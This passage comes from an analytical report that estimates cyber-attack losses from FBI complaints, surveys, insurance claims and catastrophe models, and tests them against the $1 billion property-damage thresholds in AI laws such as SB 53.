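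CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* puts the combined cost to the two retailers at £270 million to £440 million, very roughly $360 million to $600 million. M&S probably bore most of it. Tuncdogan (2025), in *How M&S responds to its cyber-attack could have a serious impact*, put the expected reduction in M&S's profits at £300 million, more than the low end of the combined range. Even if the attack is counted as one incident and all lost income is included, the cost falls well short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold, though the upper estimate exceeds SB 1047's $500 million.

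The public accounts for 2026 are less detailed. Early in the year an Iranian attack hit Stryker, an American medical technology company, but Computer Weekly's report does not give its cost. The Centre plans to start publicly assessing American attacks in 2027. That would give state regulators an outside estimate of total losses, which none of the three state laws requires anyone to produce.

### Damage to property and loss of property

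The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both cover intangible property and exclude lost equity value, but neither defines "damage" or "loss".

The main federal statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, defines "damage" and "loss" separately. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. "Loss" means any reasonable cost to any victim, including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the data. It also includes lost revenue and other consequential damages if they result from an interruption of service. The Act lets federal prosecutors add together losses from a related course of conduct.

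Under the federal definitions, NotPetya caused damage on every machine it encrypted, and the attacked companies' lost sales were losses. But SB 53 does not adopt those definitions. Its phrase "loss of property" most naturally means that somebody no longer has a thing they owned. A developer could argue that Congress wrote a special definition to bring lost revenue within "loss", and that California's legislature had that model available and did not follow it.

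The cases on corrupted data are a limited obstacle to counting data losses under SB 53, because they interpreted the word "physical" in insurance policies. SB 53 does not use that word, and it expressly includes intangible property. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut wiped programming from a distributor's mainframes, and a federal court in Arizona held that "physical damage" could include loss of access, use and functionality. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company that lost a database in a computer crash had not suffered a "direct physical loss".

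The law is fairly favourable to treating data as property. Applying California law in *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court recognised an internet domain name as intangible property. It asked whether the interest could be precisely defined, whether someone could possess or control it exclusively, and whether the owner had a legitimate claim to that exclusivity. A company's private files would usually meet this test. New York's highest court reached a similar result for electronic records in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), holding that their owner could sue someone who wrongfully kept them. Erasing a customer database is therefore probably property damage, and the cost of restoring it is a natural measure of that damage.

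Future sales would fail the *Kremen* test, because a company does not possess or exclusively control them. The better argument for counting business interruption is that the owner of a wrecked machine loses its use as well as the machine itself, and California courts have long allowed compensation for both. In *Reynolds v. Bank of America* (1959), the state's Supreme Court let the owners of a destroyed aeroplane recover for the loss of its use while they replaced it. On that approach, the income that Maersk lost while its booking systems were down is part of the value of the damage to those systems.

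*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) limits that argument. A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and the company sued over the lost working time. The California Supreme Court held that this loss was not an injury to Intel's computers, which had kept working normally. An attack that encrypts the machines is different because it stops them from working normally. An attack that only copies files, or that leads managers to switch off healthy systems as a precaution, is harder to classify. JLR's shutdown of its own IT may raise that problem, depending on what the attackers had already damaged.

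The case for counting customers' losses is the weakest. When gas leaked for months from a storage site near Los Angeles, nearby businesses lost trade but suffered no damage to their own property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court called these "purely economic losses" and refused to allow a negligence claim for them. New York's highest court took a similar view in 2001, in a case brought by shops that lost business after a building collapse closed the streets around them. A Merck customer who could not get medicines is in a position much like that of those shops.

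All of these are insurance or liability cases, and none interprets SB 53. A court might read a reporting law more broadly than a rule about who must pay, especially as the act calls for liberal construction. The exclusion for lost equity value could also support a broad reading, because a definition that covered no financial losses would not need to exclude one. That argument is fairly weak, because shares are themselves intangible property, so shareholders' losses could have counted even on a narrow reading without the exclusion. The share prices of the eight NotPetya victims fell by about 5 percent on average when they disclosed their damage, and legislators had an obvious reason to exclude such losses.

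The deletion of "rights in money" from an earlier draft also suggests a narrower reading. The text gives good support for counting restoration costs, arguable support for counting the attacked company's lost income, and little support for counting the losses of businesses whose own property was unharmed. A ransom should count in any case, because the victim has parted with money. Legal fees and fines probably should not, even though they result from the attack.

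SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own list of critical safety incidents, which includes the theft or alteration of a model's weights if it results in any amount of property damage or loss. But the chapter uses this list only to define which employees it covers, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. It protects these employees when they warn about a violation of the act's rules for developers or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which still has a $1 billion threshold for property.

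### NotPetya on three readings

The table applies a narrow, a middle and a wide reading of property loss to the two largest attacks.

| Reading | Losses included | NotPetya | Jaguar Land Rover, UK only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Cleaning, restoring and replacing systems and data | $108 million itemised; perhaps $470 million to $850 million for the eight companies | No separate figure; a very small part of $2.55 billion |
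| Middle | The above, plus the attacked companies' business interruption | About $1.8 billion | More than $1.27 billion |
| Wide | The above, plus losses of customers and suppliers | About $9.1 billion | $2.55 billion |

Only Mondelez and Nuance reported their restoration costs separately, and together these came to $108 million. Restoration made up 47 percent of the total loss at Mondelez and 26 percent at Nuance. If the other companies' shares were in the same range, all eight together spent between $470 million and $850 million on restoration. Merck's accounts are consistent with this. Its expenses before insurance were about $330 million of a total loss of roughly $715 million in 2017, and they included factory costs unrelated to repairing computers. Merck did not expect the attack to significantly impair its inventories or the intangible assets behind its products, so its loss included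 few of the write-downs one would expect after a warehouse fire.

Victims outside the table could still bring the narrow total above $1 billion. If the narrow total is 40 percent of direct losses, as it is for the two companies combined, direct losses would have to exceed $2.5 billion, slightly more than the $2.4 billion that company reports support. Ukraine was the intended target, and its losses alone may well have made up the difference. This is hard to prove because few organisations publish what they spent on reinstalling computers.

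The middle total is much more robust. Mixing lost sales with lost income inflates it, but correcting for this does not bring it below the threshold. If 60 percent of the $1.8 billion was lost sales, and the companies avoided costs equal to half of those sales, about $1.3 billion would remain. JLR's own loss also meets the threshold on this reading, though by a smaller margin. It would be a little more than $1 billion at the bottom of the Centre's range, assuming JLR's share was still just over half.

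The wide total for NotPetya, which adds the customers' $7.3 billion to the eight companies' losses, is close to the White House's figure of $10 billion. The similarity is probably a coincidence, and in any case is not confirmation, because the study leaves out Ukraine, which the White House presumably counted, and nobody has published evidence that the official figure included customers' lost profits.

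The single-incident rule makes little difference to any of these totals, because all of the losses came from one release of self-spreading code. A customer's lost profit results from the same attack as a wiped server, though less directly. In a case of cascading loss, the word "property" therefore limits the total. M&S and the Co-op are a harder case, because intruders entered two separate companies. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's reasons for treating them as one event have no legal force, and a developer could fairly argue that there were two incidents.

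A modern NotPetya would also have to involve conduct by a model that the statutes cover. The state laws' cyberattack clause would not apply if military hackers directed the operation and a model only wrote the code for them. The FRONTIER Act is broader because its weapons clause adds "cyber weapon" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers a model that provides assistance in developing one if that assistance is not publicly available. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", but malware built to cripple a country's computer networks is a clear example.

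Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act specifies where the damaged property must be, so on their plain wording, losses in Copenhagen or Kyiv count as much as losses in Los Angeles. California courts presume that state laws do not apply to events outside the state, and a developer might invoke that presumption. It fits poorly here, because the duty to report falls on the developer, and counting foreign losses does not regulate anyone abroad.

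A territorial limit would change the result for NotPetya even on the middle reading. Merck, FedEx, Mondelez and Nuance, the four American companies in the table, reported $1.34 billion in combined losses. FedEx's $400 million arose at its European delivery business, and excluding it lowers the American total to $942 million. None of the four had its headquarters in California, so a count limited to that state would start near zero. An American count would also exclude the Cyber Monitoring Centre's entire estimate for JLR, which covers only losses in the UK.

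## Complaint statistics and surveys of many small losses

Merck and Maersk had to tell their shareholders what NotPetya cost them. Small businesses and individuals publish no such accounts, so estimates of dispersed losses come from complaints to the authorities and from surveys. Both sources give yearly totals far above $1 billion, made up almost entirely of losses that are each a tiny fraction of that amount.

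### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime, mostly from people and businesses in the United States. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, an average of $20,699 per complaint. In 2024 the centre received 859,532 complaints, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026). Losses that year were $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint.

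The 2025 total is nearly 21 times SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but it would take more than 48,000 complaints with an average loss to exceed that threshold.

The average loss is a poor guide to the typical complaint. *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a study for the research organisation GovAI (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), reports that only about 256,000 of the 2024 complaints involved an actual loss of money. The typical complainant therefore lost nothing, while those who did lose money lost about $65,000 on average.

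| Complaints to IC3 in 2025 | Number | Reported loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,699 |
| Cyber-enabled fraud | 452,868 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 |
| of which investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| of which business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| Cyber threats (five categories) | 10,153 | $518 million | $51,000 |
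| of which data breach | 3,963 | $435 million | $109,800 |
| of which ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

Fraud accounts for 85 percent of the reported losses. The largest part is investment fraud, in which criminals typically befriend people online and persuade them to put savings into a fake cryptocurrency platform. The five categories that the FBI calls cyber threats are data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. Reported losses from all five came to $518 million for the whole year, about half of SB 53's threshold for a single incident.

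Some losses are hard to classify as either fraud or intrusion. In business email compromise, a criminal redirects a company's payment, sometimes by breaking into an email account and sometimes by imitating one. Breaches of personal data, which cost victims another $1.3 billion, belong to neither group.

SB 53 can cover fraud, because its definition includes theft by an unsupervised model, and theft in California includes taking money by deception. Most of the $20.9 billion therefore fails to count because of the single-incident rule, not the type of loss.

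### What complaints leave out and what they count twice

Most victims never complain. The head of IC3 said that complaints in 2016 came from only 10 to 12 percent of American victims. Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate for fraud at around 14 percent, and Lukosiute and colleagues find rates of 10 to 18 percent for businesses. Some victims do not report because they are ashamed, and others do not know that they are victims. When the FBI contacted 3,780 people in 2025 whom it had identified as targets of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78 percent did not know about the fraud.

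Dividing the 2025 total by a reporting rate of 10 percent gives about $209 billion, and a rate of 18 percent gives $116 billion. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives an estimate between the two. The true figure is probably lower, because the division assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, and someone who has lost a house deposit has more reason to file a complaint than someone who has lost $200.

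Under-reporting would also hide much of a campaign like the one against 20,000 small firms. If 10 to 18 percent of the firms complained, the FBI would receive 2,000 to 3,600 complaints, covering $120 million to $216 million of the $1.2 billion lost.

Complaints also leave out most recovery costs. The FBI's ransomware figure excludes lost business, time, wages, files, equipment and the fees of outside specialists. It also omits cases reported to local FBI offices, and some victims give no loss figure at all. These omissions explain how 3,611 ransomware complaints could add up to only $32 million, when Marks & Spencer expected a single attack to reduce its profits by about £300 million. For intrusions, the FBI's figures therefore omit the cost of restoring systems, which is among the losses with the strongest case for counting as property damage under SB 53.

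Complaint data also contain a smaller error that overstates losses, because banks sometimes stop a fraudulent transfer after the victim has reported it. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team helped freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to take in 3,900 cases. Lukosiute and colleagues think it is unclear whether every loss in the complaint data is permanent, but the frozen money is only about 3 percent of the losses reported that year.

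Double counting can happen in several ways. One person may file two complaints, and the FBI removes such duplicates only "as much as possible". Adding up the FBI's tables can count a loss twice, because the FBI assigns each complaint one crime type but also applies labels that cut across the types, such as cryptocurrency ($11.4 billion) and AI ($893 million). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted $7.9 billion in investment scams for 2025, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. Adding that to the FBI's $8.6 billion would also double-count any loss reported to both agencies.

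A loss can also be counted more than once as it passes from one victim to another. When a bank refunds a customer for a disputed card payment and then reclaims the money from the shop, all three can report a loss, although the thief took the money only once. Under-reporting probably has a much larger effect than any of these errors, and the true total could be several times the reported one.

### How one answer can dominate a survey

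Surveys avoid the reporting problem because researchers decide whom to ask. Their main weakness is that each answer stands for a very large number of people. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* how badly this can distort loss estimates.

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 adults in a country of 200 million adults, so that each respondent represents 200,000 people. Twenty respondents report losses, nineteen of $500 each and one of $50,000. These total $59,500, which gives a national estimate of $11.9 billion, with $10 billion of it from one person. If that person typed an extra zero and really lost $5,000, the estimate should have been $2.9 billion. The median loss among victims is $500 in both cases.

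Such mistakes do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the national estimate by $100 million, while a respondent who invents a $50,000 loss raises it by $10 billion. Schneier's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* reproduces a version of the argument with a larger survey of 5,000 people, in which one false claim of $25,000 adds $1 billion to the estimate, an amount equal to SB 53's threshold.

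In a 2006 FTC survey of about 4,900 people on identity theft, researchers discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimated losses. The FTC's published estimates fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. These swings are more likely to be noise than a real fall and recovery in identity theft.

The rarity of cybercrime makes surveys of it even less reliable. One survey of 4,000 people included only about three victims of phishing, the use of fake messages to obtain passwords or money. If victims are five times as likely as other people to answer a survey about crime, the estimated crime rate will be about five times too high. If 1 percent of people are victims and another 1 percent falsely claim to be, half of the reported cases could be invented.

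Florêncio and Herley conclude that the surveys of their time should not be trusted at all. That may go too far. Exaggerated answers can make estimates too high, but sampling can also make them too low. If $50,000 losses are real but rare, most samples of 1,000 people will include nobody who suffered one. In the example, replacing the large answer with another $500 loss lowers the estimate to $2 billion. Their advice that researchers should publish the median as well as the mean, and check the largest answers individually, still holds.

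### Four kinds of cost

Estimates also differ because researchers count different things. In 2011 a report for the UK Cabinet Office put the cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion a year. Most of that was supposed theft of companies' secrets, and many experts did not believe it. The Ministry of Defence then asked a group of academics what was actually known. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, replied with a framework that researchers still use:

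- **Criminal revenue** is the offenders' gross takings, such as the money a gang withdraws from its victims' bank accounts.
- **Direct loss** is the damage a victim suffers, including stolen money and the time it takes to restore an account.
- **Indirect loss** falls on society because a type of crime exists, for instance when people stop trusting online banking.
- **Defence cost** is spending on prevention, such as antivirus software, staff training and policing.

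The cost to society is the sum of the last three. It excludes criminal revenue because the victims' direct loss already includes the stolen money.

Counting only the money that criminals receive can miss almost all of the cost of cybercrime. The botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost more than $1 billion worldwide.

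Only direct loss can count towards the thresholds in the AI laws. Indirect losses and defence costs, as Anderson and colleagues define them, are largely independent of particular victims, so nobody could assign them to one incident. Some direct loss would not count either, because a victim's time and distress are not property. National totals for the cost of cybercrime therefore include amounts that would not count towards the thresholds.

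Most of the group repeated the study seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019). They found much the same pattern, although payment fraud had more than doubled in value. Tax and welfare fraud cost the typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year, payment fraud cost tens of dollars, and new computer crimes (those that could not exist without the internet) cost tens of cents.

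The last figure depends heavily on what the category includes. The 2019 study describes the need to decide whether NotPetya, a state operation, was a cybercrime at all. If NotPetya cost $10 billion, or more than a dollar for every person on earth, including it could add more to the figure than all the other crimes in the category combined.

### The cost of a typical incident

The best-known figure for companies comes from a 2016 study by Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND. The study covered more than 12,000 American incidents from 2005 to 2015, which the insurance-data firm Advisen had collected, according to Richard Anderson's *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates*. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports that the typical breach cost about $200,000 and that most incidents cost companies less than 0.4 percent of their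 annual revenue. At $200,000 each, 5,000 breaches would cost $1 billion.

Romanosky used the median because a few huge breaches, such as those at Target and Home Depot, pull the average up. He told NetDiligence (2015) that the average was "a very misleading figure". This pattern, called a heavy-tailed distribution, also appeared in later data from the Cyentia Institute, where the median was about $200,000 and the mean was $19 million (Claims Journal, 2020).

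A later RAND project found only about 900 events with cost estimates in Advisen's data for the same years, so Romanosky's cost figure probably rests on a similar number rather than the full sample of 12,000. The database also over-represents incidents that made the news or that companies had to disclose. It would rarely include a break-in at a local accountancy firm, which suggests that the typical loss among all businesses is well below $200,000.

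### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

A British government survey supports that suspicion. Of the 2,180 businesses of all sizes it covered in 2025, 43 percent had experienced a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16 percent had suffered a harmful outcome, such as stolen money or corrupted software. The worst incident cost these firms £8,260 (about $10,600) on average.

These rates imply that about 98,000 of Britain's 1.43 million businesses with employees suffered harm. Their worst incidents cost slightly more than $1 billion in total, or about $10,000 per firm. British businesses therefore lose as much as SB 53's threshold every year through small, separate incidents.

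The estimate is based on about 150 businesses before weighting (16 percent of 43 percent of 2,180). The cost data include fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, a size class that includes companies with more than 100,000. The average could change considerably depending on whether the sample happened to include one of the largest companies, and the government cautions against extrapolating from its cost figures.

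Lukosiute and colleagues extrapolate anyway, but they say so and aim only for an order of magnitude. They had reviewed 27 estimates of global losses, ranging from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Some of the largest came from RAND models that estimated what attackers could destroy but not how likely they were to do it. One model treated every asset as exposed, including cornfields.

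To estimate a worldwide figure from the British survey, Lukosiute and her co-authors triple the cost of the worst incident to account for other incidents, add the public sector, and scale the result up to the size of the world economy. This gives about $200 billion a year for businesses. The tripling is their own judgement, which they describe as highly uncertain.

The estimate for individuals uses a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which Herley, a critic of such surveys, helped conduct. The survey covered six types of crime and implied an average loss of $49 per adult, including $38 from bank and card fraud. About 1 percent of respondents had lost money to bank or card fraud, so roughly 108 people account for more than three-quarters of the estimate.

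The next step, scaling up from the six crimes to all cybercrime against individuals, is less reliable. It requires dividing by the six crimes' share of the total. Lukosiute and her co-authors list that share as 14 percent, based on 2024 complaints, but calculate with 30 percent, the share at the time of the original survey. This gives about $200 billion worldwide, whereas 14 percent would give about $440 billion.

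Their final estimate is about $500 billion a year, including $100 billion of defence spending, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They exclude lost revenue as an indirect cost, although under the Anderson framework a victim's own lost revenue would be a direct loss. SB 53's threshold of $1 billion is 0.2 percent of their central figure, so a criminal campaign could exceed it without visibly changing any global estimate.

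### Scale, trend and common causes

These sources are good enough to establish the scale of losses. Every serious estimate puts yearly losses at many times $1 billion, and correcting for under-reporting only raises the FBI's total. The sources are less reliable on trends. IC3 complaints rose by 17 percent in 2025, but an increase in the reporting rate from 10 to 11.7 percent would have had the same effect with no additional crime. Changes in reporting are less likely to explain large, sustained trends. Reported losses from investment fraud rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, and victims are unlikely to have become nearly twice as willing to report them in two years.

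Complaint totals give very little information about which losses share a cause. The FBI sorts its published figures by type of crime, victim's age and victim's location, but not by offender. If thieves steal a company's customer database and use it to defraud a thousand people, the FBI counts the company's complaint as a data breach and may count the customers' complaints as identity theft or card fraud, with nothing in the published tables to connect them.

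Investigators can sometimes link losses through bank details in the complaints. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the following month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The FBI found the match in its records. But the account's owner was the victim of another scam and was acting on instructions, so the match linked the two payments but didn't identify the thieves.

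Larger groupings are possible. In December 2025 Indian police, working with the FBI, broke up a call-centre network in Noida that had deceived more than 600 Americans. Investigators used complaints to IC3 to attribute more than $48.7 million in losses to the network, about 5 percent of the threshold. The case is one of the clearest examples of many small losses with a proven common source. The ten most frequently reported types of ransomware together accounted for just over $16 million in losses. Even grouping losses by type of ransomware may be too broad, since separate gangs often rent the same software.

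Surveys cannot show whether many small losses came from the same attacker. The government's researchers heard from about 150 of the estimated 98,000 British firms that suffered harm. They extrapolated the total from their sample, so nobody can check whether the same attacker broke into the other firms.

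## Insurance claims and models of catastrophic cyber loss

Insurers usually check invoices, forensic reports and the victim's accounts before they pay a cyber claim, which makes their records more reliable than unverified complaints. They also cover thousands of firms, so they can notice when many policyholders have lost money to the same software flaw or failed supplier. They have good reason to look, because enough claims from a single cause could bankrupt them, a danger the industry calls accumulation risk.

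### What claims show

A claim shows what the insurer paid, which may be far from what the victim lost. Under a policy with a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit, a firm that loses $30,000 receives nothing, while firms that lose $320,000 and $20 million both receive $250,000. Many victims have no cyber policy. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) cites evidence that insurance leaves more than 90 percent of cyber losses uncovered.

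Two organisations that track insured losses set thresholds for a cyber catastrophe: PCS uses $250 million worldwide, and PERILS uses $500 million in the United States. Both are lower than SB 53's $1 billion, but they count only insured losses. If insurers pay a tenth of the cost, $250 million in claims corresponds to about $2.5 billion in losses.

Claims are most useful for finding losses with a common cause, which complaint totals and surveys rarely reveal. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to separate one-off losses from connected ones, based on the descriptions in a set of claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims each, covering over 5,000 claims. When they checked 300 of the connected claims by hand, they found that the model had misclassified four.

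In one of the errors, the language model counted a 2023 loss as part of the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. The ransomware gang BlackCat caused both, but Henderson and colleagues treat them as separate events. They do count thefts from many organisations through one flaw as a single event. The largest event in their data is the 2023 campaign in which criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from the organisations using it. This closely resembles the hypothetical campaign against 20,000 small firms, because one group used one flaw against many separate victims.

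### How a catastrophe model adds up a loss

Large events are too rare for insurers to rely on past claims, so they also use catastrophe models, which estimate the cost of events that have not happened. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, describe one for the failure of a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and storage. The calculation has five steps:

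1. Choose a technology that many firms share.
2. Estimate which firms depend on it, and for how much of their business.
3. Assume how long the failure lasts, how soon each firm can switch to a backup, and how long it needs to recover afterwards.
4. Put a price on each day of disruption.
5. Add up the losses of all the firms.

For the fourth step, Lopez and Nkameni start from a rule in a 2018 report by Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The rule values a lost day at 1/365 of a firm's annual turnover. For example, a firm might have sales of $36.5 million a year, or $100,000 a day, and run 80 percent of its cloud-based business on the failed provider. The provider is down for five days. After two days, the firm starts a backup that restores 60 percent of the affected work. Once the service returns, the firm needs four more days to get back to normal.

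If the firm relied entirely on that provider, it would lose $200,000 in the first two days and $120,000 in the next three. During the recovery the daily loss would shrink steadily from $40,000 to zero, adding $80,000. The total is $400,000, and 80 percent of that is $320,000. If 5,000 similar firms use the provider, their combined loss is $1.6 billion.

That total would exceed SB 53's threshold if all of it counted as property damage, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check. With 2,500 customers instead of 5,000, it would be $800 million. The Lloyd's rule also counts lost turnover rather than lost income, so it doesn't subtract costs the firms saved. If those costs equaled half of lost sales, the original total would also fall to $800 million.

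The main purpose of a catastrophe model is to show what happens when many losses occur at once. If an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1 percent chance per year of an outage costing $150,000, and the outages are independent, it can expect about 100 claims and $15 million in losses every year, with little variation. If all the policyholders use one provider that fails once a century, the yearly average is still $15 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1.5 billion in the year the provider fails.

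Lopez and Nkameni model ordinary years separately from a year in which a provider's failure hits all its customers. They do not assign a probability to such a failure because they consider it impossible to estimate one accurately.

Malicious software spreads differently from an outage, since each infected firm can infect others. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) adapts an epidemic model to treat firms as susceptible, infected or recovered. The paper tests the model against attacks attributed to the LockBit ransomware group between May and July 2024, then applies it to 2,929 firms in the Paris region. It measures risk as the chance that total losses over a period exceed a given sum. Insurers also calculate the chance that the largest single event exceeds that sum, which is much closer to SB 53's test.

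### Scenarios from $700 million to $16 trillion

The best-known scenario is an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. Lloyd's (2023), working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, estimated the cost at $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is the probability-weighted average of three versions of the attack, calculated on the assumption that the attack happens. The mildest version would cost $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion.

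Multiplying each version's loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $140 billion. This could be the expected loss for five years or for one, because the period the probabilities cover is unclear. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32 percent chance of occurring within five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would make 3.32 percent the chance in a single year.

The scenario measures lost economic output, including the effects of disrupted supply chains and weaker consumer confidence. Most of that is not property damage, but the distinction hardly matters for SB 53. If just 0.05 percent of the $2.2 trillion loss were property damage, it would exceed the $1 billion threshold.

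The scenario's probability is harder to defend. On its web page for the scenario, *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's acknowledges that there are few precedents and little public data. It adds that payment companies mostly run their own software and share few systems, so an attacker would need extraordinary skill to disrupt them all. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) finds it hard to give much credibility to such predictions when they extrapolate so far from so little data. The most expensive past event on his list, the SoBig worm of 2003, cost $73 billion in 2025 dollars, about a fiftieth of the Lloyd's average.

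Other researchers get much lower figures. Martin Eling, an insurance economist, and two colleagues recalculated six widely discussed extreme scenarios using a single method from disaster economics that traces how lost output in one industry affects others. Their estimates ranged from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. In the American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks*, Eling calls such losses generally insurable but stresses the uncertainty.

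Henderson and colleagues extrapolate from insurance claims. Assuming that the MOVEit breach cost $2 billion, they expect a $200 billion event about once in 206 years and a $2 trillion event about once in 900. Lloyd's expects a loss of roughly $2 trillion once in 30 years, 30 times as often. Neither figure is precise. The 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years and depends on costs rising in proportion to the number of victims.

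Some modellers start from real attacks that could have been worse. CyberCube's *Understanding Cyber Tail Risk with Counterfactual Analysis* takes the SolarWinds breach and the WannaCry ransomware, both of which cost insurers little, and changes the details that limited the damage. The resulting scenarios stay close to real events, but the modeller still chooses which details to change and by how much.

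CyberCube sells its models to insurers, and firms at Lloyd's sell cyber insurance, so both benefit when companies worry about large attacks. But the industry can also gain from reassuring estimates, which help attract capital. Henderson and colleagues argue that cyber risk is more acceptable to insurers than its reputation suggests. Their claims data are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

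### How heavy the tail is

Romanosky's breach costs had a heavy tail, and other researchers have measured how heavy the tail of cyber losses is. They often describe the largest losses with a Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here X is the loss from one attack, m is the smallest loss the formula covers, and a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent makes very large losses more common. When a is 2, losses above $1 billion are a quarter as common as losses above $500 million, and when a is 1 they are half as common.

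If a is greater than 1, the average loss is am/(a − 1). If a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. Real losses are finite, but the average in a database keeps rising as researchers add cases, because eventually one loss exceeds most of the earlier ones combined.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated the exponent from the number of personal identities lost in each breach. Later studies used monetary losses. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) took cyber cases from a database of companies' operational losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used Advisen, the database behind Romanosky's study of typical breaches, but could use only 3,792 of its 132,126 incidents because the rest lacked a loss figure or company details. Eling, Ibragimov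 and Ning compared Advisen with SAS, a database of losses above $100,000. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed more than 200,000 complaints to the French gendarmerie.

| Study | What it measures | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost per breach | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Eling and Wirfs | Cost per incident | 0.6 to 0.7 |
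| Malavasi and colleagues | Cost per incident, Advisen | Below 1 |
| Eling and colleagues | Cost per malicious incident, Advisen | 0.90 (95% interval 0.63 to 1.17) |
| Eling and colleagues | Cost per malicious incident, SAS | 0.97 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.29) |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Reported damage per complaint | Above 1 (finite average) |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims per multi-victim event | 0.74 |

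*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review that gives the range for Eling and Wirfs, also gives tail exponents for other kinds of insurance. The exponent was about 1 for fire losses at one reinsurance broker, and it is between 1 and 2 for most major damage losses in a standard Swiss solvency test. By these estimates, cyber losses have a heavier tail than losses from most physical disasters that insurers cover.

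The French result contradicts most of the others, probably because the victims differ. The gendarmerie receives reports mainly from individuals and small businesses outside the big cities, none of whom can lose as much as Merck did. The commercial databases, Advisen and SAS, contain more large companies and fewer small losses. The French data are therefore a better guide to dispersed losses than the commercial databases, which are more useful for studying single attacks on large firms.

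Even with the commercial databases, it is unclear whether the average loss is finite. Eling and colleagues based their estimates for malicious incidents on the largest 87 losses in Advisen and the largest 67 in SAS, and both intervals include values above and below 1. In Henderson and colleagues' data, two distributions with thinner tails fit about as well as a pure power law, and under either one the most extreme events would be much rarer.

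After correcting for slow reporting, Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents grew exponentially over two decades, while the typical size of a loss did not change significantly. On average, 182 days passed before anyone noticed an incident, and another 836 before it entered Advisen's database, partly because the company added many old cases later. A database with such delays can't help a developer that must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

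### A worked calculation

Suppose criminals carry out 100,000 independent attacks a year, each costing at least $50,000, and the losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5. That exponent is higher than most of the estimates, but it gives a finite average loss of $150,000 per attack, for an expected total of $15 billion a year.

The chance that any one attack costs more than $1 billion is (50,000/1,000,000,000)^1.5, or about one in 2.8 million. With 100,000 attacks a year, an attack that large happens about once in 28 years, and one above $500 million, the figure in SB 1047, about once in 10 years. Attacks above $1 billion make up only 0.7 percent of expected losses, so a single-incident rule with a $1 billion threshold would exclude more than 99 percent of expected losses even if every dollar counted as property damage.

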